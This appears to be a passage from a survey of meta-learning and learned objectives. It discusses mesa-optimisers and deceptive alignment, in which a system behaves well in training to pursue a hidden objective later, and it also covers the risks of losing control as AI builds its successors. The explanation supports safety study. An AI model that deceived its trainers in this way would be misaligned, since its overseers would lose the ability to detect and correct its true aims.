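Safety researchers have worried about what a system might aim for when training, rather than a person, determines its objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the best-known version of this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a system for its results, and that system may itself be an optimiser, meaning it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser. Its objective only has to produce good results during training, so it may differ from what the designers wanted. For example, if every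 target in training is on the right, an agent that aims to go right does as well as one that aims for the target.

A learned loss fits part of this description, because it makes the inner loop an optimiser with a learned objective. However, people built this optimiser deliberately and know where its objective is stored. They might not know where to find the objective of an optimiser that arose inside a large network. They can also test the learned loss on chosen examples or replace it. It is still hard to work out what aim the loss encodes, because only its gradient affects the agent.

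How far a learned objective can depart from the intended one depends on the learning rule's inputs. A reward-free loss can't respond to a change of goal unless the change affects its inputs, but Disco103 can because it receives the task's reward. Metoyer's searched rewards are a practical example of this mismatch, since they failed once the agent had a shortcut for satisfying them.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deception, where a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later. To do this, a system would have to represent its own training and plan around it. The small loss network in Evolved Policy Gradients is very unlikely to do this. A large model that learns through its memory is a more plausible candidate, since any objective it had would be hidden among its weights and activations.

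Automating more of the process makes these problems harder to manage. Kirsch and Schmidhuber warn that a learned learning algorithm will be harder to interpret and to monitor for biases. Clune thinks that a system produced by an AI-generating algorithm is less likely to share human values than one that people build piece by piece. Competition between agents might produce deception and violence because they help an agent survive, and some developers might use such competition anyway if they thought it was faster. Clune also thinks a search could suddenly cross an important threshold, and its creators would realise only afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that AI building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

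People can try to correct an ordinary agent by changing its reward, but Hughes and colleagues note that an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change, and its results are unpredictable by design. If the system's discoveries become too complex for people to follow, it stops being open-ended for them, because they can no longer learn from what it produces. It might still be open-ended for an AI observer with a better memory, so Hughes and colleagues argue that safety requires giving priority to human observers.
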